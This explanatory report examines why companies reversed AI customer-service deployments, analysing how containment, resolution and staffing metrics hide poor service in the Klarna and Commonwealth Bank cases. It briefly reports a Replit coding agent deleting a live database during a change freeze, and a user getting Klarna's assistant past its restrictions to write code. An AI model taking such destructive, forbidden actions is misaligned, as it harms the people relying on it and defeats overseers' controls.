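# When companies reverse AI agent deployments: how declining quality went unnoticed and how to detect it

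## What a reversal is and how automated work is usually measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task, such as settling a customer's request, with little or no human involvement in each case. Companies and public agencies have given systems like this work that people used to do, from answering bank customers to taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Some of these organisations cut staff, or announced that they would, but later hired people, cancelled the cuts or scaled the system down. This report calls such a change a reversal. In some of the best-known cases, the organisation had first published good figures about the system.

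An organisation can report good figures while providing poor service, without falsifying anything. In September 2025 the telephone line of the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, had an "average speed of answer" of seven minutes. This is the average time callers are counted as waiting on hold before a person answers. The agency counted zero minutes for callers who accepted its first offer of a callback, although callbacks that month took about 62 minutes to arrive, according to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general. About 25 million calls ended without service over the fiscal year. The auditors still judged the seven-minute figure accurate because it followed the agency's definition, and found that service had improved during the year.

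The long callbacks are an example of a hidden failure, meaning one that does not show in the figures an organisation uses to judge a system. The agency did record callback times, but separately from the headline number. Other failures are obvious to anyone present, even without figures. CERIAS's *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a round-up on the blog of Purdue University's information-security centre, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and how a customer ordered 18,000 waters from Taco Bell's automated drive-through. Hidden failures, by contrast, can continue for months because the regular reports give nobody a reason to look for them.

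### Kinds of reversal

Some companies reverse a deployment by hiring people. In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in its customer service and that the result was "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna then began recruiting freelance customer service staff. Its existing staff worked for outside suppliers, so "rehiring", as the episode is often described, is not quite the right word. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* describes the change as a move from outsourcing to direct employment, perhaps with a financial motive of its own. According to CERIAS, Ford brought in roughly 350 veteran engineers, only some of them former employees, after its automated design and quality systems missed flaws.

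A cancelled job cut is a different event, because the organisation drops a plan to remove people but may keep using the software as before. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a "voice bot", an automated system that speaks with callers. Government Technology reported that the bank's union disputed the reasoning before a workplace tribunal, and that the bank conceded the roles "were not redundant".

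In the remaining kind of reversal, an organisation withdraws the system itself or narrows it to fewer sites or easier tasks. McDonald's, for example, ended a partnership that had put AI order-taking into its drive-throughs. CERIAS describes Taco Bell as "rethinking" its voice AI, which was in more than 500 drive-throughs, but this does not yet count as a reversal.

Some of these events are stronger evidence about the AI than others. A company may hire because it is growing or because direct employment is cheaper, and it may cancel a job cut because a union has a good legal case. Withdrawing the system is the strongest evidence that it performed badly, though a contract can also end for commercial reasons. Companies that reverse a deployment usually keep using AI. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune in the same week that "we're very much still AI-first", and Ford kept its automated tools when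 it brought in the engineers.

### The path of a contact

Most of the cases concern customer service, where the unit of work is the contact, meaning one call, chat or message thread. The system first works out what the customer wants. The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot seems to have done mainly this. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, it identified the caller's question and passed the caller to a suitable specialist. Older telephone systems do the same job with menus. Newer AI agents interpret ordinary sentences, search the company's documents for an answer and can use other software to act on a request.

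According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the guide to reports in its agent-building product Copilot Studio, a session is "unengaged" until the customer's request triggers substantive work, such as a search of a knowledge source. Only an engaged session receives an outcome of resolved, escalated or abandoned.

In the simplest case, a contact ends with the customer confirming that the answer was helpful, which raises both the containment rate and the resolution rate. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the automated system solved the problem. The resolution rate is the share in which the system solved the problem or the organisation counted it as solved.

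That last clause matters when a customer receives an answer and doesn't reply. If a customer is silent for 24 hours after the last answer from Fin, the customer service agent made by the software company Intercom, the conversation counts as an "assumed resolution". Intercom bills the client $0.99 for it, the same price as for a confirmed resolution. According to the pricing page, this rule also covers customers who leave because they are frustrated with the answer, unless the software detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Under the longer version of the rules, in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved even when a customer asks for a person, the system is set to collect some information first, and the customer gives up without supplying it.

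Other vendors define a resolution differently. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets a 72-hour period and requires an AI evaluation to confirm that the answer was relevant. Microsoft uses the label "resolved implied" for a session that times out when it isn't waiting for the customer to reply. Resolution rates measured under these different rules are therefore not comparable.

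A customer may also leave before getting an answer, which makes the contact abandoned. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, the vendor records no resolution and charges nothing. The US Postal Service's automated phone line had no category for abandoned calls at the time of its inspector general's audit. It counted every call that did not reach a person as contained, including calls from people who hung up partway through the menus. USPS OIG's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) concluded that the line's containment rate, 78% between October 2020 and May 2021, was overstated. The auditors could not tell by how much, because most contained calls ended with the caller hanging up, and many of those callers may have heard what they needed and not waited for the recorded thank-you.

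"Abandonment rate" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. In Amazon Web Services' call-centre software, it covers customers who disconnect while queuing for a person, excluding those waiting for a callback. An organisation can have a low abandonment rate by this measure even if many customers give up earlier, while still dealing with the automated system.

Escalation means passing a case from the AI system to a person. It lowers the containment rate whatever the reason for it. Microsoft distinguishes between handovers that a business rule requires (such as for a transfer of more than $25,000), handovers that follow repeated failures at a task, and handovers that the customer requests. Only a handover after repeated failures is a clear sign of trouble. On the Postal Service's line, calls that needed specialist help often had containment rates below 5%, and USPS OIG considered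 this good because those callers were reaching someone more likely to resolve their problem.

Finally, there may be a repeat contact, when the same customer comes back about the same problem. Unlike the other outcomes, this one happens later, so nobody can record it when the first contact ends. It looks like a new enquiry unless the organisation links the two contacts. Fin's rules cancel a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a customer who telephones instead has started a different one.

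An invented example shows how far the rates can diverge. Suppose 1,000 people write to a company's AI agent in a week.

| How the contact ends | Contacts | Contained? | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms that the answer helped | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Customer gets an answer and goes silent | 400 | Yes | Yes, if silence counts |
| Customer leaves before any answer | 100 | Yes, under the Postal Service's old rule | No |
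| System passes the case to a person | 300 | No | No |

The containment rate is 70%. The resolution rate is 60% if silence counts as success and 20% if only confirmation does. The table does not show how many of the 1,000 had their problem solved.

### Satisfaction, time and cost

A customer satisfaction score is the average rating, or the share of favourable answers, among customers who reply to a survey after a contact. Microsoft averages replies on a five-point scale and counts 4 and 5 as satisfied. The score covers only the people who replied, who may be few. In fiscal year 2020, the Postal Service's automated line took more than 90 million calls, and about 694,000 callers, less than 1%, completed its survey. Of those who replied, 57% were very or mostly satisfied, 26% were very dissatisfied, and nearly four in ten said the system had not resolved their issue. Asking customers whether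 their issue was resolved also lets a company estimate the resolution rate without having to infer it from a lack of further contact.

Handling time is how long a contact lasts from start to finish. Call centres usually calculate it from the employee's side. Genesys' *average handle time (AHT)*, a definition from a maker of call-centre software, gives this formula for incoming calls:

average handling time = (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ number of contacts handled

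The time a customer spends getting a problem solved differs from handling time because it can include waiting and a second or third attempt. Even the employee's time is harder to record than the formula suggests. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency's chat service by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found reports in which one employee appeared to handle 603 live chats at the same time, although the system allowed only three. Technical staff suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which distorted the handling time and everything the software calculated from it.

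Cost per contact is usually calculated from handling time. The Postal Service paid about $0.79 a minute for a member of its call-centre staff, and a package-tracking call took 7 minutes and 27 seconds on average, so each call cost $5.91. A contained call added no cost. USPS OIG multiplied the difference by nearly 12 million contained tracking calls and estimated savings of close to $69 million for fiscal year 2020. But contained calls include people who gave up, so part of those savings came from callers who never got help. USPS OIG also cautioned that the savings would be smaller if staff had taken the simple calls too, since that might have shortened their average call.

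### What "the work of 700 agents" means

Organisations often convert all this into staff. A full-time equivalent is a workload expressed as the number of full-time staff it would occupy:

full-time equivalents = (contacts × staff time per contact) ÷ hours one full-time person works in the period

The best-known figure of this type comes from Klarna's February 2024 announcement, which FF News carried in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", meaning human employees. If a full-time month is about 160 hours, 700 people supply 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each conversation. The estimate is proportional to that time, so if staff needed twice as long per conversation, the same chats would equal the work of 1,400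 people.

A workload figure in full-time equivalents does not show how many people were dismissed. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna did not employ customer service agents itself but bought the work from large outside providers. Its average need had fallen from 3,000 agents to "a little more than 2,000". He later said that nobody had been laid off and that the company had simply stopped using some outsourced agents, Customer Experience Dive reported. By his account, Klarna cut nobody from its own payroll, but that doesn't show what the suppliers did with the people they no longer needed for Klarna. The Commonwealth Bank's 45, by contrast, were positions that people held.

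### Four questions for each case

Each reversal raises the same four questions: what the organisation measured, what those measures left out, who noticed the problem, and how long it took. The time has two parts, from the system's launch to the first sign of trouble and from that sign to the decision to change course. The first sign is usually the hardest of these events to date, since staff may have seen it well before anyone said so in public.

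The US tax agency's chatbot is a useful example of how automated work is measured, although it is not a reversal and the chatbot, which gives preprogrammed responses, is not an AI agent in the full sense. The agency's reports tracked the number of chatbot sessions and live chats, waiting times and handling times, but not what users thought. The chatbot asked people whether its information had been helpful, but officials told auditors at the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The auditors found the problems in March 2025, when the chatbot had been in service since December 2021, by typing 53 keywords into the search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot did not recognise the term or gave an insufficient response.

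## Klarna's customer service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company best known for its buy-now-pay-later service, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. The figures it published after the first month were very good. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that quality had fallen, while the company kept publishing much the same figures.

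### The first month's figures

Klarna announced its results on 27 February 2024. The text, which FF News carried and which also appears in OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about the company as an OpenAI customer, made these claims about the assistant's first month:

- It held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents.
- Its customer satisfaction score was on par with that of human agents.
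- It resolved requests more accurately, which led to a 25% drop in repeat inquiries.
- Customers resolved their "errands", Klarna's word for requests, in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.
- It would improve Klarna's profit by an estimated $40 million in 2024.

Klarna did not define any of these measures in its announcement. It compared the assistant's satisfaction score with its human agents' score but gave neither number. It did not say how soon a customer had to come back to count as a repeat inquiry, or whether a phone call after a chat counted. Because the data covered only one month, the repeat-inquiry figure could not have included customers who came back later, such as someone still waiting for a refund after six weeks. Klarna also gave no resolution or escalation rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 2.3 million conversations ended with a human agent.

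The drop from 11 minutes to 2 is in the customer's time, and much of the 11 minutes was probably spent waiting. The 700 figure works out to just under three minutes of staff time per conversation. Human agents in Klarna's chat service handled several customers at once, according to *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview with Siemiatkowski in the newsletter Big Technology, so a customer would have spent part of the 11 minutes waiting while the agent helped someone else.

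Klarna's numbers also suggest that the assistant had the easier chats. It handled two-thirds of all chats but did the work of only 700 agents, about 23% of the 3,000 or so that the company normally needed. Some of the 3,000 may have answered phone calls and emails, which would explain part of the gap, and the rest would make sense if the assistant's chats were short and simple.

### Where the $40 million came from

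Siemiatkowski explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024) that the $40 million was the difference between Klarna's budget for outside suppliers that year and what it now expected to spend on them. The figure was therefore a forecast, made after about a month of use, and Klarna had not published the budget behind it. Siemiatkowski did not mention the cost of building and running the assistant, which Klarna would have to subtract to calculate the gain in profit.

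A saving of $40 million across 700 agents is about $57,000 each. Gergely Orosz calculated $19,000 each in *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), published in his newsletter for software engineers, The Pragmatic Engineer, and thought the saving plausible. He took 700 to mean the number of agents working at any one time, so round-the-clock cover would need three shifts, or 2,100 people. That conflicts with Siemiatkowski's statement to CBS News that Klarna needed 700 fewer full-time agents in total.

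Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter on financial technology, took these figures from Klarna's F-1, the document that a foreign company files before selling shares in the United States. The fall of $37 million in 2024 is close to the $40 million forecast, but spending had fallen by $47 million the year before, when the assistant did not yet exist. This doesn't refute the forecast, because Klarna measured it against a budget and the value of purchases through its service was growing. But something else was already reducing the cost of customer service. Klarna had been outsourcing more of its operations in those years, according to the Bloomberg interview of May 2025 that made the company's doubts public.

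### An early test from outside

Orosz tried the assistant within two days of the announcement by buying something through Klarna and asking about it. It always answered within 20 seconds. It seemed to find the relevant part of Klarna's help documents and quote or summarize it, adding the price, shop and date of his purchase. It did the same in good Hungarian, his native language. He spent 15 minutes probing it and could not get it to state anything false. When he asked about a subject it wasn't allowed to discuss, it passed him to a person. Another user, however, got past the restrictions and had it write computer code.

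Orosz concluded that the assistant could replace most first-line support, the staff who answer routine questions before better-trained colleagues get involved. On X he was blunter, calling it "underwhelming" and "basically" a filter in front of human support (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, Fortune). He found a limited system that handed over anything difficult, but no sign of a bad one. One person's session can't confirm or contradict an average over millions of conversations.

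He also doubted that Klarna needed a language model to achieve the savings. Other companies had automated routine questions years earlier with phone menus and self-service pages, and Klarna apparently had not done much of this. Siemiatkowski admitted in May 2025 that Klarna was "not necessarily the best company in the world" at phone menus and lists of common questions (Floyd March, 2025, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). A company with so little automation can expect a large gain from almost any competent system.

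### Two mistakes about the number 700

The figure of 700 customer service agents refers to the amount of work Klarna's assistant took over, which suppliers' staff had been doing. Many accounts instead say or imply that Klarna dismissed 700 workers and replaced them with the assistant. Siemiatkowski wrote on X at the time that these suppliers employed 200,000 people and that, in the short term, the agents would move to other clients. Neither he nor the suppliers appear to have published a count of how many did.

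The other mistake is to link the assistant to Klarna's layoffs in May 2022, because the numbers happen to match. Klarna laid off nearly 10% of its 7,000 employees, or about 700 people, and later said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. Silicon Canals put the two numbers side by side in its report on the launch, without saying that one had caused the other. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* said the company laid off around 700 employees in 2022 "to make way for the new technology". That technology could not have been the OpenAI assistant, since OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the layoffs, in November 2022, and Klarna's partnership with OpenAI began in 2023. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna laid off about 800 people because investors' mood had changed, and that none of those who left were customer service agents.

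Klarna's own workforce shrank substantially afterwards. The company stopped recruiting in October 2023 and did not replace people who left. Its filing with the US securities regulator lists 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, as the trade publication Payments Dive reported. Each fall was about 21%, close to the 20% of staff who, Siemiatkowski says, leave in a normal year. The numbers fit his claim that the company shrank through departures, but they cover the whole company and give little information about customer service, where most of the people were employed by other companies.

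### The change of course

Siemiatkowski first hinted publicly at the shift in February 2025, when he wrote on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans!" CX Today later identified the post as the start of the shift. On 8 May, Bloomberg published an interview in which he said that cost had been too predominant a factor and that the result was lower quality. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reprints the interview in full.

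In context, the remark is less clearly about AI than the headlines suggested. Siemiatkowski said that cost had weighed too heavily "when organising this", but it is unclear from the sentence what "this" meant. His next sentence was about investing in "the quality of the human support". In the version The Star printed, Bloomberg opened by saying that his pursuit of cost-cutting, "fueled by advancements in artificial intelligence", had gone too far. An updated version, Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), narrowed the claim to cost-cutting "in customer service".

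The remedy he announced was also about people. Klarna was testing what he called "an Uber type of setup", in which freelance agents log in from home and choose their own hours. He hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers. Two such agents were working at the time. The long-term aim was for freelancers to replace the "few thousand" agents Klarna still used through suppliers. He did not propose taking any work away from the assistant. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human, but he had already told CBS News a year earlier that this option was important and still existed.

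In September, *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) summarised a Business Insider story in which three employees said the company had moved colleagues from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service. Klarna had first told these colleagues that their roles were "no longer a priority" and put them in a pool for reassignment. Business Insider could not establish how many people this affected. The moves may show that Klarna needed more customer service staff than the freelance pilot supplied, that it had too many staff elsewhere, or both.

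A week later, as Klarna listed its shares in New York, Siemiatkowski told Reuters, "We probably over indexed a little bit on that". According to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), he was referring to using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement. He said the company had been trying to correct course for six months. His other comments in the article were about the whole business. For example, dropping Salesforce's software had saved about $2 million, which he considered insignificant to investors who wanted growth. Klarna had more than two dozen open jobs on its website.

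The best available date for Klarna's decision to change course is March 2025, six months before that interview and a little over a year after the assistant's launch. This date is approximate because it relies on a rounded figure from Siemiatkowski, who made the decision. It is not known when the problems began. Siemiatkowski says he noticed them himself, and Customer Experience Dive quotes him as saying that when he challenged the work internally, he saw "too much focus on cost". No regulator, union or court examined Klarna's customer service in public, so there is no independent account to compare with his.

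### Klarna's reply

Klarna rejected the story that its AI had failed. A spokesperson told Fortune the next day that the company was still "AI-first" and was keeping its policy of not replacing employees who left. The freelance service agents were the only exception. A week later Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong and that the assistant was getting more work. It could explain to customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do at launch, and it was "eating up into level-two support", the tier that handles harder problems.

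In its first-quarter results that month, Klarna reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, and that customer satisfaction had held steady since the assistant was introduced. Klarna called the service "consistently high quality", Customer Experience Dive (CX Dive) reported. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna again said customer satisfaction with the assistant was "on-par" with satisfaction with human agents.

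The table sets these claims beside the original ones. A dash means that the accounts of that date give no new figure.

| | February 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million errands | – |
| Share of chats | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | – |
| Workload, full-time equivalents | 700 | About 800 | 853 |
| Satisfaction compared with people | On par | Same average score | On par |
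| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer | – |
| Time to resolve | Under 2 minutes, from 11 | 2 minutes, against 11 | – |
| Saving | $40 million, forecast for 2024 | – | $60 million, period not stated |

Klarna's estimate of the assistant's workload rose while the volume of requests apparently fell. At 160 hours a month, 800 people working on 1.3 million errands would spend about six minutes on each, twice the time that the first month's figures imply. Klarna did say that the assistant was taking on harder requests, which would take longer. But "conversations" and "errands" may be different units, since a customer could need two conversations to settle one errand. Klarna may also have changed its estimate of how long a person would take. Unless we know how Klarna calculated these figures, the rise from 700 to 853 is weak evidence that the assistant was doing more.

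The $60 million saving is also hard to verify because it depends on what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, which nobody outside the company can observe. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell, although critics could attribute the increase in total cost to bringing people back.

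Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" and was almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle more complicated questions, but she gave no number of complaints. She also said that Klarna had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the agents were never its employees. She suspected that Klarna pushed hardest on costs as it prepared to sell shares, when good efficiency figures were most valuable to it.

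Klarna's case counts as a reversal because the company restored staff, hiring people for service work during a hiring freeze. The known scale of the hiring is very small, however, and much of the plan would replace one group of human agents with another. There is no evidence that Klarna scaled the assistant down. The claim that Klarna replaced its staff with AI, regretted it and hired them back is wrong in nearly every part. Klarna's own account, that the programme went on as planned, omits its chief executive's statements that service had suffered and that the company had to correct course.

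### The position in 2026

The company has not changed direction since. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs (Fortune, 2026). If a fifth of the staff left every year and Klarna replaced nobody, the workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years, so the forecast leaves room for some hiring. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, published the same month, Klarna (2026) credited "AI-enabled productivity" for a 49% fall in headcount since 2022 and revenue of $1.24 million per employee. The release contains no figures for customer satisfaction, repeat inquiries or resolved requests.

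In Klarna's release for the second quarter of 2026, Siemiatkowski says, "We measure our progress in transaction margin dollars" (Klarna, 2026), meaning revenue minus transaction costs, including losses on credit. Klarna published its third-quarter results on 17 November, and PYMNTS's report on them, *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026), opens with spending on Klarna's payment card. The same day, Klarna announced a "Klarna AI-assistant", which *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) describes as a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys things for the user. It is a different product from the assistant that answers customer service questions.

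### Good figures and lower quality

In May 2025, Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had not dropped, less than two weeks after its chief executive told Bloomberg that quality had dropped. CX Today noted at the time that the interview conflicted with the published figures. It suggested that the figures might have worsened since publication, or that the problem was in something they did not measure.

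Klarna may have been repeating its first measurements, which would not show a later decline. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries and the fall from 11 minutes to 2 were the same in May 2025 as in February 2024, though an assistant that had taken on harder work for over a year would be unlikely to produce identical results. The 82% improvement in response times that a spokesperson claimed in May 2025 also matches the fall from 11 minutes to 2. Klarna's statement that satisfaction had held steady since the launch is evidence against a large decline, at least among customers who answered the survey, but Klarna published no scores with it.

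Another explanation is that the assistant handled easier cases. In the remarks Floyd March reported, Siemiatkowski said customers were more satisfied with the assistant on basic tasks, such as checking whether a payment had gone through, and with a skilled person on complex ones. If so, equal average scores compare different work, with people handling the harder cases. Orosz's test and the gap between two-thirds of the chats and 23% of the workload both support this explanation. It explains how a good average could hide poor service for customers with difficult problems, but not why quality would fall, unless those customers were also getting worse help once they reached a person.

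That may be what Siemiatkowski meant. He criticised the suppliers' agents for "limited product knowledge" and for following "rigid templates", and he planned to replace them. He later said that satisfaction with the agents Klarna had hired directly was "through the roof". If the human service had been poor, "on par with human agents" was a low standard, and the assistant could meet it every month without providing good service. The accounts also fit this reading, since costs fell steeply before the assistant arrived. In that case, Klarna would have chosen both cheap outsourcing and AI because it preferred low costs, and the assistant's figures could be accurate while the service as a whole got worse.

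Klarna also had information that it did not publish. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the key metric was whether the assistant made fewer and less severe mistakes than people, but the company's announcements include no error rates. By late 2025, Klarna was conducting more than 200 customer interviews a week about its service, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Interviews can reveal complaints that a satisfaction score misses, and they may be how Klarna learned of the problems. The only broad figure it gave investors that November was a net promoter score of 73, which is the share of customers who would strongly recommend a company minus the share who would not. That score covers everything Klarna does, including its credit and its app, so it doesn't measure customer service separately.

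Siemiatkowski may also not have based the remark on any measurement. He talks freely, and in both the Bloomberg and Kantrowitz interviews he compared himself to Elon Musk for promising things too early. "Lower quality" may have been his impression, or a way to introduce a new service that he wanted Klarna to be known for.

Of these explanations, weak human support best fits Siemiatkowski's words and Klarna's actions. But most of the evidence for it comes from Siemiatkowski, who was recruiting replacements for the suppliers' agents when he criticised them. Satisfaction scores over time for the assistant, the suppliers' agents and Klarna's own recruits, separated by type of request, would settle much of the question. Klarna does not appear to have published any of these scores, or any other data showing the decline he described.

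## Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot and the 45 cancelled job cuts

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced 45 job cuts linked to its voice bot in late July 2025 and cancelled them within a month. The cuts affected the bank's own employees, and their union could challenge the bank's reasoning before a tribunal, whereas nobody outside Klarna could check that company's figures.

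### From launch to apology

The bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff. In July the bank told the union that it would cut 90 roles and tied 45 of them to the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Those 45 were in the Customer Service Direct unit. The bank justified the cuts to the union by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In public it said only that "some roles and work can change" as it invested in technology. At the time, it also had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail bank, iTnews reported.

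The Finance Sector Union disputed both the cuts and the 2,000 figure behind them. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, it asked members for evidence and said the bank had not substantiated the figure and would not explain how it had chosen the roles. The union then took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal.

The bank cancelled the job cuts around 20 August, before a hearing set for the 25th. It told Information Age, a magazine for Australian computing professionals, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and said they could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* describes the weeks before the reversal as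 a "review" of the roles. The bank announced no change to the bot.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA sacking Australian workers while hiring for the same role in India* quotes the clause that defines redundancy in the bank's agreement with its staff. A position is redundant if a substantial part of the work is "no longer required by us to be done by anyone", if the work moves beyond commuting distance, or if the bank splits the duties among other positions. For someone who answers phones, the first test depends on how many calls are left to answer, not on how many a bot has taken away.

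Because the bank withdrew the cuts, the Commission did not have to rule on them, and it does not appear to have published anything about the 45 roles. It did intervene in a separate dispute over 283 redundancies the bank had announced in June. Commissioner Katrina Harper-Greenwell found that the bank had conceded that some of those cuts corresponded to jobs in Bangalore, according to MPA's *CBA faces scrutiny over redundancies as union slams offshoring push*. The bank put the number at two. In a statement quoted in *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’* (Robbie, 2025), a spokesperson said the bank had originally described those two roles as no longer required. The voice bot played no part in that dispute, but in that case too the bank had misjudged whether it still needed the work.

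### The two accounts

| | The bank | The union |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the bot | It reduced calls by 2,000 a week | The bank gave no evidence of this |
| Total calls | Conceded in August that they had risen | Calls were rising when the bank announced the cuts |
| How the bank coped | No detailed public account | Managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer calls |
| What went wrong | The assessment left out relevant "business considerations" | Management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise would continue |

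The Finance Sector Union gives its fullest account in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, which calls the bank's claim about call volumes "an outright lie". It may not have been a lie, because the bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week away from staff while the total rose by more than that. The concession that calls had risen comes from an Australian Financial Review report, which Lee summarised in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The concession contradicts a claim that staff had less work, but not a claim that the bot was handling some calls.

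Accounts also differ on whether the 2,000 was a forecast or a reported result. The Market Online, a stock market news site, describes it as a reduction the bank expected, in which case the bot may simply have fallen short of a forecast. But in its appeal to members, written during the dispute, the union treats the figure as a reduction the bank said had already happened. The union's account is better evidence because the bank made the claim to the union.

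According to the union, management admitted that the bank had not properly considered that an increase in calls "would continue over a number of months". If so, the bank knew calls were rising and assumed the rise would soon end. The bank's own phrase, "business considerations", is vague and could cover this and many other reasons. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the same newspaper report, says the bank admitted underestimating its staffing needs. The bot had been running for at most eight weeks when the bank announced the cuts, which is a short time to tell a temporary rise from a lasting one.

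### Calls removed and calls remaining

Neither side has published the number of calls, but a hypothetical example shows how both could be right. Suppose customers make 100,000 calls a week before a bank installs a bot. If the bot then settles 2,000 calls a week but customers make 5,000 more, staff have to answer 103,000.

| Calls per week | Before the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers make | 100,000 | 105,000 |
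| Bot settles | 0 | 2,000 |
| Staff must answer | 100,000 | 103,000 |

The bot really does save 2,000 calls, because without it staff would have 105,000 to answer. They still have 3,000 more than before. The saving comes from comparing the present with an imagined present that has no bot, while the number of staff needed depends on the calls that remain:

calls for staff = calls customers make − calls the bot settles

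If the bank now cuts the number of staff needed to answer 2,000 calls, the remaining staff can answer 98,000 calls but will need to answer 103,000. The shortfall of 5,000 calls equals the growth in demand. The cut would be safe only if demand stayed flat or the bank had spare staff to begin with.

A very small rise in call volume would have cancelled out the bot's reduction of 2,000 calls a week. Information Age put the Commonwealth Bank's contact centre staff at 2,400, so that reduction is less than one call per person per week. If each of them took 100 calls a week, the total would be 240,000, and the bot would have removed less than 1% of it. Customer Service Direct may have been only part of that workforce, in which case the share would be larger.

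The 2,000 calls also seem too few to explain 45 jobs, even if demand had not grown. At 38 hours each, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours a week, or 51 minutes for each call removed. The US Postal Service's package-tracking calls took about seven and a half minutes. At that length, 2,000 calls would keep six or seven people busy, or perhaps ten with breaks and the time between calls.

The gap could have innocent explanations. The bot could have shortened the calls that staff still took by sorting callers first. Saving 22 seconds on each of 240,000 calls would make up the difference. Some of the 45 may have worked part time, and not all of them spent their days on the phone. Rose's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* reports that Kathryn Sullivan, who had been with the bank for 25 years, had spent the last few writing scripts and testing responses for a chatbot called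 Bumblebee. The union also said that the bank was hiring for similar roles, with messaging duties, in India. The bank has not published how it got from 2,000 calls to 45 roles, so it isn't clear how much, if at all, the decision depended on the bot.

### How well the bot worked

No published evidence shows that the bot answered callers badly. The bank has not released the bot's resolution rate, error rate or number of complaints, and the union's case was about workload. The documented failure was that the bank wrongly forecast how many staff it would need, which could have happened even with a very good bot.

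The bank has not said why calls rose, but the bot could have been at fault. If a caller gave up on the bot and rang again later, the bank may have counted the first contact as a call removed and the second as new demand. If many callers did this, poor answers would have produced both the bank's saving and the staff's extra work. Calls could equally have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, and only a count of repeat contacts could distinguish between the two explanations.

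### How the problem came to light

According to the union's members, managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones in the same period that the bank declared 45 of their colleagues surplus. If so, someone at the bank must have approved the overtime, and the bank's rosters and payroll already contained evidence against the cuts. The people who decided on the cuts either did not look at that evidence or expected the extra work to be temporary.

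The bank might not have noticed the problem from waiting times either. It had credited its AI-powered messaging app with a 40% reduction in call centre waits, according to American Banker. But overtime also shortens queues, so waits can stay low while staff take on more and more work.

Staff reports can reveal such problems quickly, but they don't measure them. The union asked members to complete the sentence "My job has been impacted by offshoring or AI because…" and told them their experiences would strengthen its case. People with a grievance are the most likely to answer such a request, and their answers can't show how far calls had risen. These reports were useful because they were specific. A manager can check in an afternoon whether team leaders have been answering calls, and the bank's concession later confirmed the central point.

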